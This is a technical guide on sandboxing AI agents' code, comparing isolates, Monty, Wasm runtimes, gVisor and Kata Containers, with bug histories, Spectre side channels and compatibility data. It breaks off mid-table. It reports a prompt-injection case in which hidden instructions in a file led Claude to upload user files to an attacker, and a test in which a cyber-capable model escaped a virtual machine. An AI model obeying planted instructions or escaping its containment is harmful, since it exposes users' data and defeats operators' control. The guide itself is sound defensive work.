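Cloudflare concedes in its *Security model* that V8 is extraordinarily complicated and has a wider attack surface than a virtual machine. It therefore uses namespaces and seccomp to put the whole process in a second sandbox with an empty file system and no network access. This sandbox can be stricter than an ordinary container, which needs some file access to start its program, because Cloudflare loads the runtime first and then blocks every file-related system call before any customer's code arrives. A separate proxy process handles outgoing web requests and refuses those addressed to internal services.

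Cloudflare also keeps free-plan customers out of the processes that serve large companies, and it usually deploys V8 security fixes within 24 hours. An operator who adopts isolates without these additions gets much weaker protection than Cloudflare has. Cloudflare's separate Sandbox SDK runs each sandbox in its own virtual machine.

### Small interpreters for model-written code

Monty, made by the software company Pydantic, is a Python interpreter written from scratch in Rust for running unreviewed code written by a model. The interpreter itself cannot open a file, connect to a server or start a program. In an example from Pydantic's *Monty*, a model has to work out how long a chocolate bar could power a 10-watt bulb. The model writes a script that calls a function named `nutrition`. Monty doesn't have that function, so it pauses the script and passes the call to the host application, which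 returns 230 kcal. The script then resumes, does the arithmetic and prints 26.7 hours.

Several routes that defeated pysandbox don't exist in Monty. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists `compile`, `globals` and the `traceback` module among the missing features. Scripts also can't use `del`, `yield`, custom exception types or any third-party package. They can use functions, simple classes and parts of the standard modules for JSON, CSV files, dates and statistics. The spreadsheet script would fail when it tried to import pandas. The host could convert the workbook to CSV, and a model that sees the error could probably write a simpler script that works.

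Other Python runtimes keep more of the language but take longer to start. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* gives these times, most of them measured in September 2026 on an Apple M3 Max computer:

| Runtime | New sandbox | Ten commands in an existing sandbox | Python coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.8 ms from an open pool, 5 ms with a new pool | 0.4 ms | A subset, with no third-party packages |
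| CPython on Wasmtime | 16 ms if compiled in advance | 180 ms | Almost full, but no threads, network sockets or subprocesses |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | Full, with almost all libraries |

The comparison somewhat favors Monty. Its 0.8 ms is the time to take a worker from a pool that is already running, while the others start from nothing, so it is fairer to compare 5 ms with Wasmtime's 16 ms. Monty also keeps variables between commands, while the test has to rerun all the earlier commands each time on the other two. The 11 ms difference hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a model to write each script, so the choice should usually depend on which libraries the agent needs.

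Pyodide is CPython compiled to Wasm to run inside a JavaScript runtime, in this case Deno. It supports pandas and NumPy, but Pydantic rates its security on a server as poor. Python code in Pyodide can run any JavaScript in the surrounding runtime, so the protection depends on what Deno allows that JavaScript to access. Pydantic is promoting its own product, but its reasoning applies to any Wasm program, because the functions a program imports determine how well it is confined.

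### Bugs and careless host functions

A language runtime cannot confine code if it fails to enforce its own rules. In 2026 Pydantic offered a $5,000 bounty to anyone who could steal a secret from Monty, and a researcher succeeded in less than 48 hours. Pydantic traced the escape to two bugs. Monty's garbage collector, which frees memory that a script no longer needs, could free a list while Monty was still sorting it. A small part of the interpreter that bypasses Rust's usual safety checks then kept using the freed memory, where the attacker could place other data.

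Pydantic fixed the flaw, and its *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped in the second round. That is encouraging, but a few months of bounty hunting can't rule out similar bugs. Pydantic (2026) labels version 1.7.0, released on November 24, as production-ready, but acknowledges that it can never make a Monty process fully crash-proof against hostile input.

Wasmtime has had serious bugs too. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) announced fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, including two critical ones that allowed sandbox escapes. Both critical bugs were in compilers that turn Wasm into machine code. A valid WebAssembly module could still reach the host's memory because the compiler had translated it incorrectly.

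Neither critical bug affected the default settings. One required the Winch compiler, which is not the default, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026). The other was in the default compiler, Cranelift, but according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* advisory, it affected only 64-bit ARM processors on which the operator had switched off protections against Spectre, a family of processor attacks.

The Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, reports in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) that its members used new language-model tools to find a significant set of vulnerabilities over three weeks. Attackers can use similar tools, so operators should be ready to update a runtime within days of a fix.

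An operator can also undo the confinement by exposing unsafe host functions, even if the runtime has no bugs. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that host functions run with the application's full authority. A function that takes a product code and returns a price is fairly easy to make safe. One that fetches any web address gives the script access to every server the application can reach, possibly including internal ones. The host has to check each argument as it would any other untrusted input. For files, Monty opens an approved folder once and looks up every path relative to it, so neither `..` nor a symbolic link can lead outside it.

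### Side channels within a process

Even a runtime without bugs can leak data. To save time, a processor may predict the result of a bounds check and continue before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work, but that work can still leave data in the cache, a small, fast memory. Later accesses to cached data take less time, and Spectre attacks use these timing differences to infer data that the code has no permission to read. This kind of indirect leak is called a side channel.

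Spectre attacks are harder to stop when programs share a process, because many kernel and hypervisor defences work by separating one process or virtual machine from another. Google's V8 team has said that V8 cannot defend against Spectre on its own. In 2018, after researchers disclosed the attacks, Google turned on site isolation for desktop Chrome, which puts pages from different websites in separate processes.

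Cloudflare wanted to run many customers' code in one process, so it restricted that code's ability to measure time. The time a Worker can read doesn't advance while its code runs, and Workers have no threads that could serve as a substitute clock. Cloudflare also monitors scripts for signs of an attack and moves suspicious ones into separate processes.

In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen tested these defences on Cloudflare's live service, using a remote server as their clock. They read a secret they had planted in another Worker at up to 12 bits per second, with more than 99% accuracy. At that rate, an attacker could read a 256-bit key in about 21 seconds. An earlier attack leaked only 120 bits an hour. The monitoring failed partly because it moved a script only after the script's current run had finished, and the researchers could keep one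 run going for hours.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness, and its later changes block this attack. One of them uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that restricts access to parts of a process's memory, to stop one isolate from reading another's. Schwarzl and Pedersen caution that these keys do not stop every form of Spectre. Cloudflare points out that virtual machines have no complete fix either, though they can benefit from defences in the hypervisor.

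An agent's operator can reduce the risk by keeping secrets out of the process that runs the code. Monty's Python package now runs scripts in separate worker processes, which start without the application's environment variables, where passwords and keys are often stored. A script that escapes the interpreter would still have the application's operating-system privileges on the same machine. Each worker is reused for up to 1,000 sessions by default, so an operator whose users don't trust each other should set that limit to one.

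### Which agents can use these runtimes

Language runtimes suit agents that write short scripts to combine the results of a few approved functions. An accounting assistant might fetch 200 invoices through one host function, add up the overdue amounts for each customer and return a table. The script needs only basic Python, and because the runtime starts quickly, running many such scripts adds little overhead. Monty leaves limits on memory and running time off by default, so the operator has to set them. Without them, an endless loop can tie up a machine even if the script never escapes the runtime.

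These runtimes are a poor fit for a coding agent because they leave out abilities it needs, such as using a shell, installing packages, compiling native extensions and starting the programs it is testing. A host function that runs any command would restore those abilities but remove the confinement. The fit is less clear for data analysis. Pyodide offers pandas but starts slowly and has a weaker boundary, while CPython on Wasmtime needs a special build of every package that contains C code.

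Operators can also put a language runtime inside a kernel or virtual-machine sandbox, so that a bug in the runtime does not immediately expose the host. Pydantic's commercial server runs Monty in a container on a separate machine, and it can switch a session to full CPython when a script needs more of Python than Monty supports. Monty's guarantees don't apply after the switch, so the container or virtual machine around CPython has to confine the script.

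## Running agent code under gVisor

gVisor's kernel runs as an ordinary program on the host. Google released gVisor as open source in 2018 and is now donating it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which accepted the project in September 2026. Perot and Chen (2026) name OpenAI and Anthropic among gVisor's users in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*.

An operator installs gVisor as `runsc`, a replacement for the `runc` program that sets up ordinary containers, and can keep using Docker. A component called the platform intercepts the script's system calls and passes them to the Sentry, a kernel inside each sandbox that answers them. A separate process called the Gofer has access to the container's files.

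### How a script opens a file

Suppose the spreadsheet script opens `sales.xlsx`, which is in a host folder that the operator has mounted in the container. With gVisor's default settings, the call takes this route:

1. Python calls `openat` through the C library, as it would anywhere. Before the script started, gVisor placed a very restrictive seccomp filter on its process. The filter makes the host kernel refuse the call and send the script's thread a signal, SIGSYS.
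2. A signal handler that gVisor installed in the process copies the details of the call into memory shared with the Sentry, then asks the Sentry to handle it.
3. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file tree and checks permissions. Because the file is on the host, the Sentry then makes an `openat` call of its own, starting from a file descriptor for the mounted folder that the Gofer gave it at start-up.
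4. The host kernel opens the file and returns a descriptor to the Sentry. The Sentry records it and gives the script a number from its own table of open files.
5. The script resumes and uses that number for later reads, which also go through the Sentry.

The host kernel opens a file, but the Sentry makes the request and sets its arguments, so the script can't send the host kernel an unusual flag or a malformed structure directly.

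This way of intercepting calls is called systrap. On x86 processors, systrap can replace the instructions for a frequent call with a jump to gVisor's code, which avoids the signal. Bogomolov (2023) explains in *Releasing Systrap* that systrap was designed to work without hardware virtualisation, so gVisor can run inside the virtual machines that most cloud customers rent.

The other supported platform uses KVM, the Linux kernel's virtualisation feature. The processor then isolates the script's memory and passes its system calls to the Sentry much as it would in a virtual machine, but gVisor doesn't emulate hardware devices. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM for physical machines and systrap inside virtual ones. *Changing Platforms* advises against running KVM inside a virtual machine in production, because this is slow and has caused security problems.

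The Sentry handles many system calls without calling the host kernel. *Introduction to gVisor security* gives the example of `getpid`, which returns the calling process's ID. The Sentry gets this ID from its own list of processes. If one process in the sandbox waits for data from another, the Sentry may call the host kernel to pause a thread, but it handles the data itself.

### The Gofer and direct file access

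The original filter around the Sentry blocked every call that opened a host file, because gVisor's developers assumed that an attacker might take over the Sentry. The Sentry had to request files from the Gofer, which opened them and sometimes passed back a descriptor. In 2023 the developers introduced a faster mode called directfs and made it the default. The Gofer still controls which folders the sandbox can reach, but the Sentry now opens files in them directly.

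With directfs, the system-call filter has to permit `openat`, but it rejects any `openat` call that would follow a symbolic link. The Sentry holds no descriptor for a folder outside the container's files. It also needs more privileges than before, including one that overrides ordinary file permissions. gVisor's developers (2023) acknowledged that the change made them rely less on the filter and more on Linux's own file-system isolation.

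Operators can restore the stricter arrangement with `--directfs=false`. Dangerzone, a tool that converts suspicious documents into safe PDFs, did this because it handles hostile files and doesn't need the extra speed. Dangerzone's *Commit graph* (2024) shows that the project had to reverse the change in October 2024 because it caused a problem on some security-hardened Linux systems, then restored it in November. The setting makes sense for agents whose scripts do little file work. Operators who run large software builds should measure its effect on speed first.

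### How a script connects to a server

When a script contacts a web server, it makes the usual `socket` and `connect` calls. The Sentry handles both in its own network stack, Netstack, which tracks the connection and turns the script's data into packets. The Sentry writes those packets to a virtual network device. According to gVisor's developers (2020), the Sentry needs at most three kinds of host system call to read and write packets. The filter around the Sentry normally blocks it from creating sockets on the host.

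An operator can bypass Netstack by choosing host networking, usually for speed. The filter then has to allow more system calls, and the script can reach the host's network code much more directly. gVisor's developers (2019) warned that an attacker could compromise the host this way. Host networking is off by default, and operators should leave it off for untrusted code.

Netstack can't determine whether a destination is safe. If the sandbox has a route to the internet, a script can upload the spreadsheet over an ordinary connection, so the operator still needs egress controls.

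### Two barriers between the script and the host

The Sentry is the first barrier. It is a separate implementation of Linux, so a bug in the host kernel's handling of a system call is unlikely to appear in the Sentry too. Its developers wrote it in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C, such as writing past the end of a buffer. They allow no C code in the Sentry, and they keep code that bypasses Go's safety checks in files whose names end in `unsafe.go` so that reviewers can find it. They also fuzz the Sentry continuously, feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes.

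Go doesn't prevent mistakes in logic, so the Sentry could still check the wrong permission or give one process another's file. An attacker who exploited such a mistake would then face the second barrier, the host kernel's restrictions on the Sentry. These include a seccomp filter, an empty mount namespace and a user namespace with few privileges. Escaping to the host therefore normally takes two exploits.

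The filter around the Sentry can be much stricter than Docker's default filter because it only has to work for the Sentry, while Docker's has to work for almost any program. The Sentry's filter also checks the arguments of some system calls, so it can allow a call for one purpose and block it for another.

The number of host calls the filter allows depends on gVisor's version and settings. Perot (2024) explains in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* that the Sentry builds the filter when it starts, according to the platform and the features the operator has enabled. The best-known figures come from gVisor's developers, who in 2019 counted 53 host calls without networking and 68 with it, compared with about 350 in Linux. Those figures predate directfs, and at that time the Sentry could not open a file at all. An operator can get an exact count for their own version and settings from gVisor's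 *package config*, the part of the source code that defines the permitted calls.

Even an exact count of permitted system calls would be only a rough measure of risk. `openat` can reach far more kernel code than a call that reads the clock, but each counts as one. It matters more whether the filter permits opening files, creating sockets or using a GPU.

### Why changing Python does not change the boundary

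A hostile script can change anything in its own process, including the Python interpreter and any policy engine there, but it can't change the Sentry, which runs in separate memory. The script also can't change the filter that intercepts its system calls or the one that restricts the Sentry's, because the host kernel holds both.

Systrap's signal handler runs in the script's process, so a script might be able to interfere with it, as with an in-process check. However, the handler only delivers messages, and the host kernel would still apply the filter if a script interfered. The Sentry would receive a false or damaged request, which it has to treat as hostile anyway.

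According to gVisor's *Security Model*, a user with root access inside the sandbox can change the sandbox's own clock, kernel settings and file attributes, but not the host's.

gVisor also avoids the gap between check and action that weakens tools which inspect a system call and then let it continue to the host kernel, because the Sentry carries out the request itself.

### What remains exposed

A script can damage files that the operator has given it without escaping the sandbox. By default, gVisor writes changes to the container's root file system into a separate layer, which leaves the original image intact, but this doesn't apply to folders mounted from the host. If the operator mounts a user's documents with write access, a script can overwrite the original spreadsheet, and gVisor will allow the write. gVisor's *Filesystem* describes a setting, `--overlay2=all:memory`, that keeps changes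 to every mount in memory. This protects the originals, but the operator has to copy out any results worth keeping. Mounting the input read-only and providing a separate folder for output is often simpler.

gVisor's `runsc do` command, meant for quick tests, gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's entire file system by default. Those files may include passwords and cloud credentials, so operators shouldn't use this default for agent scripts.

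Bugs in gVisor itself are another risk. releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor*, a list of vulnerabilities current to June 2026, includes one rated 7.8 out of 10 (high severity). Mondoo's *CVE 2025 2713* explains that `runsc` briefly kept root-like permissions when it started, which let unprivileged local users access restricted files. AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-2713 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) dates the CVE's publication to March 28, 2025. The flaw was in the program that launches sandboxes, so it matters most on machines where people who don't trust each other have accounts.

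A less severe vulnerability was in gVisor's own code. It miscounted how many parts of the program were using a mount point, which let an attacker with root access and permission to mount volumes crash the sandbox. An agent service would probably lose a session as a result. AKAOMA's *CVE-2023-7258 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2024) gives the vulnerability's publication date as May 15, 2024.

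Vulners' *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability* describes a past mistake in the filter around the Sentry. The filter allowed `renameat`, a call that renames files, when the Sentry could still access the host's file tree. An attacker who had taken over the Sentry could have renamed host files without finding a bug in the host kernel. The Sentry now runs in an empty mount namespace, so this mistake alone would do less harm.

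None of these three flaws alone would have let an untrusted script take over the host. That is encouraging, but a short public record can't show how many bugs remain. Perot and Chen, who both work on gVisor, describe its security as "empirically-equivalent" to that of virtual machines. The project's introduction calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation".

Giving a sandbox access to hardware devices can expose more of the host. A GPU's driver runs in the host kernel, so a sandboxed program that uses the GPU has to reach that driver in some form. Perot lists GPU proxying among the features that require a looser filter, and a bug in the driver could then let an attacker into the host. An operator who doesn't need a GPU, for example because the agent only summarises spreadsheets, can avoid this risk by not attaching one.

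gVisor can't stop hardware side channels such as Spectre, because the script's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor. The operator has to rely on updates to the host kernel and the processor's firmware. gVisor also leaves limits on memory and processor time to the host's control groups, which the operator has to set.

### Claude.ai's code sandbox

In claude.ai, Claude's code runs in gVisor containers on isolated servers. Each session has its own temporary file system, and no code runs on the user's computer. This keeps the possible damage small, but Claude cannot access the user's folders or keep a workspace after the session ends. The sandbox mainly has to protect Anthropic's servers and keep customers from accessing each other's data.

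Before launch, Anthropic spent most of its security effort on the newer software around the sandbox, such as network configuration, logins between internal services and the system that starts and stops containers. Its engineers reasoned that gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks by capable adversaries. They later reported that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors used across Anthropic's products had been dependable, while a proxy they built themselves had failed.

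The failure was in Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine, not in claude.ai. The proxy let the machine contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the proxy allowed because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a new proxy that accepts only the key issued to that virtual machine.

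gVisor would not have prevented this theft, because the upload used a connection that the product needed. Anthropic's experience supports using established isolation software, but it is one company's account of its own products, without figures for how often anyone attacked them. An operator can most usefully copy its priorities and give the closest review to whatever they have built around the sandbox.

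### Compatibility

The main functional risk of choosing gVisor is that a program may fail because the Sentry doesn't reproduce Linux's behaviour closely enough. gVisor's *Applications* states that there will always be missing features and bugs, and that the only real way to find out whether a program works is to try it. A gVisor compatibility table from April 2024 lists full or partial support for 274 of 350 Linux system calls on x86 processors. gVisor's table for 64-bit ARM processors listed 250 of 294 in July 2026. Both figures are for calls that programs can make to the Sentry, not calls that the Sentry can make to the host.

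Most of the missing calls are obscure, so the totals are a poor predictor of whether a particular program will run. A program may also fail on a supported call if the Sentry handles it slightly differently from Linux.

The largest published test comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. The agents practise tasks such as fixing bugs in real software projects, and automated tests check whether they succeeded. If the sandbox makes a correct solution fail its tests, training may penalise the model for a good answer.

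Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, compared ordinary containers with gVisor on 74,379 test cases from ten collections. Here are the overall result and five of the collections:

| Collection | Cases | Passed with runc | Passed with gVisor before fixes | Passed with gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
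| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

Before the fixes, gVisor passed about 1,190 fewer cases than runc. Afterwards it passed about 100 more. gVisor is unlikely to be better at being Linux than Linux is, so the small lead probably reflects tests that pass or fail by chance. The overall rates also hide some remaining differences. gVisor still passed about 65 fewer cases in Multi-SWE-RL and two fewer in terminal-bench2, while other collections went the other way. (The low scores on Multi-SWE-RL are mostly due to Tencent's unfinished test set-up, which affected both runtimes.)

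Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing runc with gVisor sacrifices almost no correctness. The figures support this for Tencent's own work, but an operator with different software should expect somewhat worse results at first, because Tencent measured the improvement on the same cases it had used to find the bugs. The result before the fixes, 1.6 percentage points below runc, may be a better guide to how gVisor handles unfamiliar software, although newer versions include many of those fixes. The three engineers are also satisfied users writing on gVisor's own website, but they published results for every collection, including those where gVisor still does worse than runc.

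One mismatch between gVisor and Linux involved `poll`, a system call that a program uses to wait for activity on its open files and connections. The program supplies a list of events to watch for, and Linux writes the results in a separate field. gVisor also changed the original list. As a result, tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, did not detect that some files had closed and kept checking them. In each agent's container, it used 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful. After engineers corrected `poll`, that processor use fell to zero.

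Another case, from the file-synchronisation program Syncthing, exposed two gaps. gVisor had not implemented `copy_file_range`, which copies data between files, so 16 tests failed. It also did not notify programs when someone emptied an existing file, so another test waited for a notification that never came. Tencent fixed both problems. Other Tencent fixes added missing system-information files and made terminals respond correctly to signals, which matters to agents that work through a command line. gVisor has accepted more than ten of Tencent's fixes into its main code.

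Some failures that seemed to come from gVisor had other causes. An Android project often failed because its build tool, Gradle, was deleting a folder while another part of the build was still writing to it. The same command also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. gVisor's slower system calls had made an existing timing bug more likely to appear. Running the cleaning and testing steps separately fixed the problem.

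Tencent used AI agents to compare logs, read source code and suggest causes for thousands of differences, and human engineers reviewed the proposed fixes. A smaller operator can use the same basic method by running a sample of the agent's real tasks under both runc and gVisor, with harmless test data, and investigating those that fail only under gVisor. Simple scripts will work almost anywhere, so the sample should include interactive terminals, software builds and any unusual libraries the agent needs.

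## Running agent code in Kata Containers and other small virtual machines

Kata Containers is an open-source project that, like gVisor, replaces `runc` and works with ordinary container images. Kata handles the script's system calls with a real Linux kernel in a small virtual machine instead of gVisor's Sentry. According to a 2021 KVM Forum presentation, Kata treats every workload as untrusted and aims mainly to protect the host and its other workloads.

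### How a Kata container starts

Kata usually runs under Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers that have to run together into a pod, and Kata gives each pod one virtual machine. The Kata Containers documentation describes the start-up, which for a new session of the spreadsheet agent would go like this:

1. Kubernetes asks containerd, the program that manages containers on each machine, to start a pod. A field in the pod's definition, `runtimeClassName`, selects Kata.
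2. containerd downloads the container image and calls the Kata shim, a program that turns containerd's standard requests into actions for one particular runtime. For an ordinary container, a different shim would call `runc`, which would start the script on the host kernel.
3. The Kata shim launches a hypervisor, which boots a virtual machine from two files, a Linux kernel and a small root file system. According to Kata Containers' *Guest assets*, the default kernel includes only the services that a container needs.
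4. A program called the Kata agent starts inside the virtual machine. (It is ordinary system software and has no connection with the AI agent.) The shim sends it instructions over vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host.
5. The Kata agent creates the container, using namespaces and control groups in the guest kernel, and starts Python inside it.

From then on, the script's system calls go to the guest kernel.

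Containers in the same pod share that guest kernel, and only namespaces separate them. In the design mentioned earlier, a policy engine runs in a second container next to the agent's. If both containers are in one pod, a script that exploits the guest kernel can also reach the policy engine. An operator who wants Kata to protect the engine has to put it in a separate pod, and scripts from different customers need separate pods for the same reason.

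Kata also protects only the pods whose definitions select it. A pod without the `runtimeClassName` field gets the machine's default runtime, usually `runc`. containerd's threat model excludes escapes through bugs in `runc` or the host kernel, and makes the system above containerd responsible for requiring Kata or gVisor for untrusted code.

### How files and network traffic cross the boundary

A virtual machine has no physical disk or network card, so software on the host imitates them. Kata mostly uses virtio devices, which exist only for virtual machines. A driver in the guest kernel places requests in a queue in memory that the guest and host share. The host software reads each request, carries it out and writes back a result.

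If the operator shares a host folder that contains `sales.xlsx`, the script's `openat` call first reaches the guest kernel. Because the folder is on virtio-fs, a file system for sharing folders with virtual machines, the guest kernel puts a request in the queue. Kata Containers' *Storage* explains that a host program called virtiofsd handles these requests, with one copy for each virtual machine. virtiofsd opens the real file and returns the contents.

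Alternatively, the operator can attach a virtual disk. The guest kernel then manages the files on it and sends the host only requests to read or write numbered blocks. This is faster, and the host doesn't have to interpret file names or folders that the script controls. Eric Ernst, then on Kata's architecture committee, proposed using virtual disks for more kinds of storage because the host would no longer need to mount the file system. In reply, Stefan (2021) suggested that the virtual machine could connect to network storage itself, which would bypass the host kernel but give the sandbox access to the storage network.

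When the script contacts a web server, the guest kernel manages the connection and sends packets through a virtual network card. Container managers normally connect a pod to the host with two linked interfaces called a veth pair, which many hypervisors can't use. Kata Containers' *Networking* explains that Kata instead gives the virtual machine a TAP device, another kind of interface, and adds two rules that copy traffic between it and the pod's usual interface. The host therefore forwards packets without running the script's socket calls, and the operator can apply egress controls on the host, where the script can't change them.

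### Kata, KVM and the virtual machine monitor

Kata manages containers and leaves the running of virtual machines to two other pieces of software, both of which people call hypervisors. One is KVM, in the host's Linux kernel. The other is a virtual machine monitor, or VMM, an ordinary program that asks KVM to create a machine, gives it memory and imitates its devices. Kata Containers can use four VMMs, all of which depend on KVM:

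| VMM | Language | Shared folders | Can pass through a physical device, such as a GPU | Kata's rating of its isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | C | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Rust | Yes | Yes | Excellent |
| Firecracker | Rust | No | No | Excellent |
| Dragonball | Rust | Yes | Yes | Excellent |

The ratings are the project's own judgement, but the reasons for QEMU's lower score are plausible. QEMU is written in C and supports far more hardware than a container needs. Firecracker offers little beyond a disk, a network card and vsock, so an operator who uses it has to supply the spreadsheet on a virtual disk or send it over the network.

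Firecracker also works without Kata. Prasakis (2026) reports in *SideKernel* that Amazon Web Services uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, and that the agent-sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use it. An operator who runs Firecracker directly has to handle the tasks Kata would otherwise do, such as preparing container images and connecting the network.

Kata Containers 4.0.0, released on July 22, 2026, changed the default runtime from one written in Go to one written in Rust, with the Dragonball VMM built in (Vancsa, 2026, *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime*). Dragonball runs in the same process as the Kata shim, which saves resources but means that a script able to take over the VMM would also control the shim. Vancsa's list of VMMs for the new runtime omits Firecracker, although Kata's documentation names a configuration file for using the two together, so operators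 should test that setup before relying on it. The Go runtime still receives security fixes and will remain until at least version 5.0.0, which the project expects in early 2028.

Vancsa lists NVIDIA GPU support only with QEMU, so an operator whose agent needs a GPU may have to accept the VMM with the largest attack surface.

### How the processor separates guest memory from host memory

Processor virtualisation, which Intel calls VT-x and AMD calls AMD-V, adds a guest mode with its own ring 0 for the guest kernel and ring 3 for programs. The guest kernel fully controls the programs in the virtual machine, but the host kernel still controls the processor.

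The processor uses two sets of tables to find the guest's data in memory. The guest kernel's tables translate a program's addresses into what the guest treats as physical addresses. KVM's tables then translate those into real locations in the computer's memory.

Suppose the host gives a virtual machine 2 GiB of memory. A hostile guest kernel can edit its own page tables to point to an address at 5 GiB, but KVM's tables have no entry for that address. The processor stops the access and passes control to KVM. The guest can't add the missing entry because KVM keeps its tables in host memory that isn't mapped for the guest.

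A script that exploits a bug in the guest kernel gains control of the virtual machine, but not the host. It can then read everything in the machine, change any shared folder that allows writing, and switch off seccomp or Landlock rules that the guest kernel was enforcing. To reach the host, it must also exploit a bug in the VMM, virtiofsd, KVM or the processor.

Control of the guest kernel also makes that bug easier to reach. An ordinary program uses a virtual disk through the kernel's driver, which writes well-formed requests, but code that controls the kernel can put any data in the request queue. Prasakis designs for this by assuming from the start that the agent has full privileges inside its virtual machine.

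### Why controls that share a kernel fail together

In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (July 2026), Red Hat argues that adding more controls to a shared kernel doesn't help once an attacker has corrupted that kernel. Its example is OpenShell, an early-stage NVIDIA project that confines agents with Landlock file rules, a low-privilege account and a proxy that blocks unapproved network connections. These controls stop different things, but all rely on the kernel, so a script that can alter kernel memory can disable the file rules and corrupt the proxy.

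Red Hat tested this with a real vulnerability, CVE-2026-31431, which let an unprivileged program corrupt the page cache, the kernel's copies of files in memory. Ordinary containers built from the same image share these copies. The engineers ran the same coding agent in three pods, one with OpenShell, one with Red Hat's version of Kata, and one with both. In each pod they ran an exploit for the vulnerability and, separately, a command that tried to send secrets to an outside server:

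| Attack | OpenShell only | Kata only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Corrupting the shared page cache | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |

Kata let the secrets out because it doesn't judge network traffic. To Kata, a request to an attacker's server looks like any other.

The page-cache test didn't show what happens after a script has corrupted a guest kernel, because the exploit failed to corrupt the cache at all under Kata. Red Hat suggests that virtio-fs handles files in a way that defeats this particular technique. The claim that the host would survive a corrupted guest kernel rests on the processor's memory separation, which is a good reason to believe it, but the test didn't demonstrate it. Red Hat also sells the Kata-based product and chose a vulnerability that suits it.

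Still, the argument is sound and also applies to Kata. KVM is part of the host kernel, so a script that corrupted the host kernel would defeat the virtual machine too. Kata's advantage is that the script has far fewer ways to reach a bug in that kernel.

### What remains exposed

The software that imitates devices has to read data that a hostile guest may have written. In an article on making virtio safer, Red Hat gives the example of a guest driver that describes its buffers with illegal values. The device has to detect this and reject the request. A missing check could let the guest overwrite memory in the VMM, which is a process on the host.

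What an attacker gains from that depends on how tightly the operator has confined the VMM. Paolo Bonzini wrote on Kata's mailing list in 2018 that a device emulator should ideally run under limits such as seccomp, but that Kata's did not. In reply, Randal (2018, *kata requirements for image formats and devices*) doubted that either virtual machines or containers were fundamentally more secure. Kata has changed a lot since then, and Cloud Hypervisor now has a separate seccomp filter for each of its threads. Operators who use another VMM should check what limits apply to it.

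Some devices also run partly in the host kernel. With vhost-net, a common option for faster networking, the kernel processes the network queues itself, as Red Hat explains in a separate article. A bug in vhost-net or KVM is worse than one in the VMM because kernel code already has full control of the host.

Shared folders carry two risks. A bug in virtiofsd might let the guest reach files outside the shared folder. And, as with gVisor, a script can damage files in a folder that the operator has made writable, even without a bug.

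INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50540* (2026) describes a flaw in Kata's runtime, which accepted a configuration file named in a pod's definition without checking it. Someone who could define pods and place a file on the host could use this to run code as root there, without any weakness in the virtual machine. A script inside a pod can't normally edit pod definitions, so the greatest risk was to services that let customers or agents create their own pods. Version 4.0.0 fixes the flaw.

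Like gVisor, Kata can't rule out processor side channels. At a panel reported by Superuser in April 2026, Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA also pointed out that an infrastructure owner can still read a Kata machine's memory. Confidential Containers, a related project, uses processor features to encrypt that memory. An operator who runs agent code on their own servers rarely needs this, but a hospital that sends patient records to someone else's servers might.

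### Reducing the exposure

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports an August test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with advanced hacking skills, escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. Schneier's verdict on such containment in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), "It won't work," is too broad, because the same model failed to escape from Firecracker. It did freeze the host, though, and Trail of Bits says it might have escaped with more time.

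Operators should give the guest as little host software to attack as possible. Trail of Bits, a security company, notes that even a virtual display adds exploitable code. A spreadsheet agent doesn't need a display, a GPU or a clipboard shared with the host. It can often do without a shared folder too, if the operator copies the input in and the results out.

Patching has to cover the host kernel, the VMM and the libraries it uses. Trail of Bits now considers a Linux distribution with rapid updates a requirement, because older distributions can take too long to adopt fixes, and some never adopt fixes that the developers didn't label as security fixes. Kata's guest kernel is a separate file, so updating the host's kernel doesn't update the guest's.

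Additional layers limit the damage if the virtual machine fails to contain the code. The VMM can run with its own seccomp filter and under an account with few privileges. Trail of Bits also recommends limiting the agent's credentials, network access and running time, monitoring it, and starting each task in a clean environment. A machine that runs hostile code shouldn't also store valuable keys, since an escape would expose them immediately.

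### Comparing the attack surface with gVisor's

Both designs make an attacker get through two barriers, but they put different software at each:

| | gVisor | Kata |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that answers the script | The Sentry, in Go | Linux, mostly in C |
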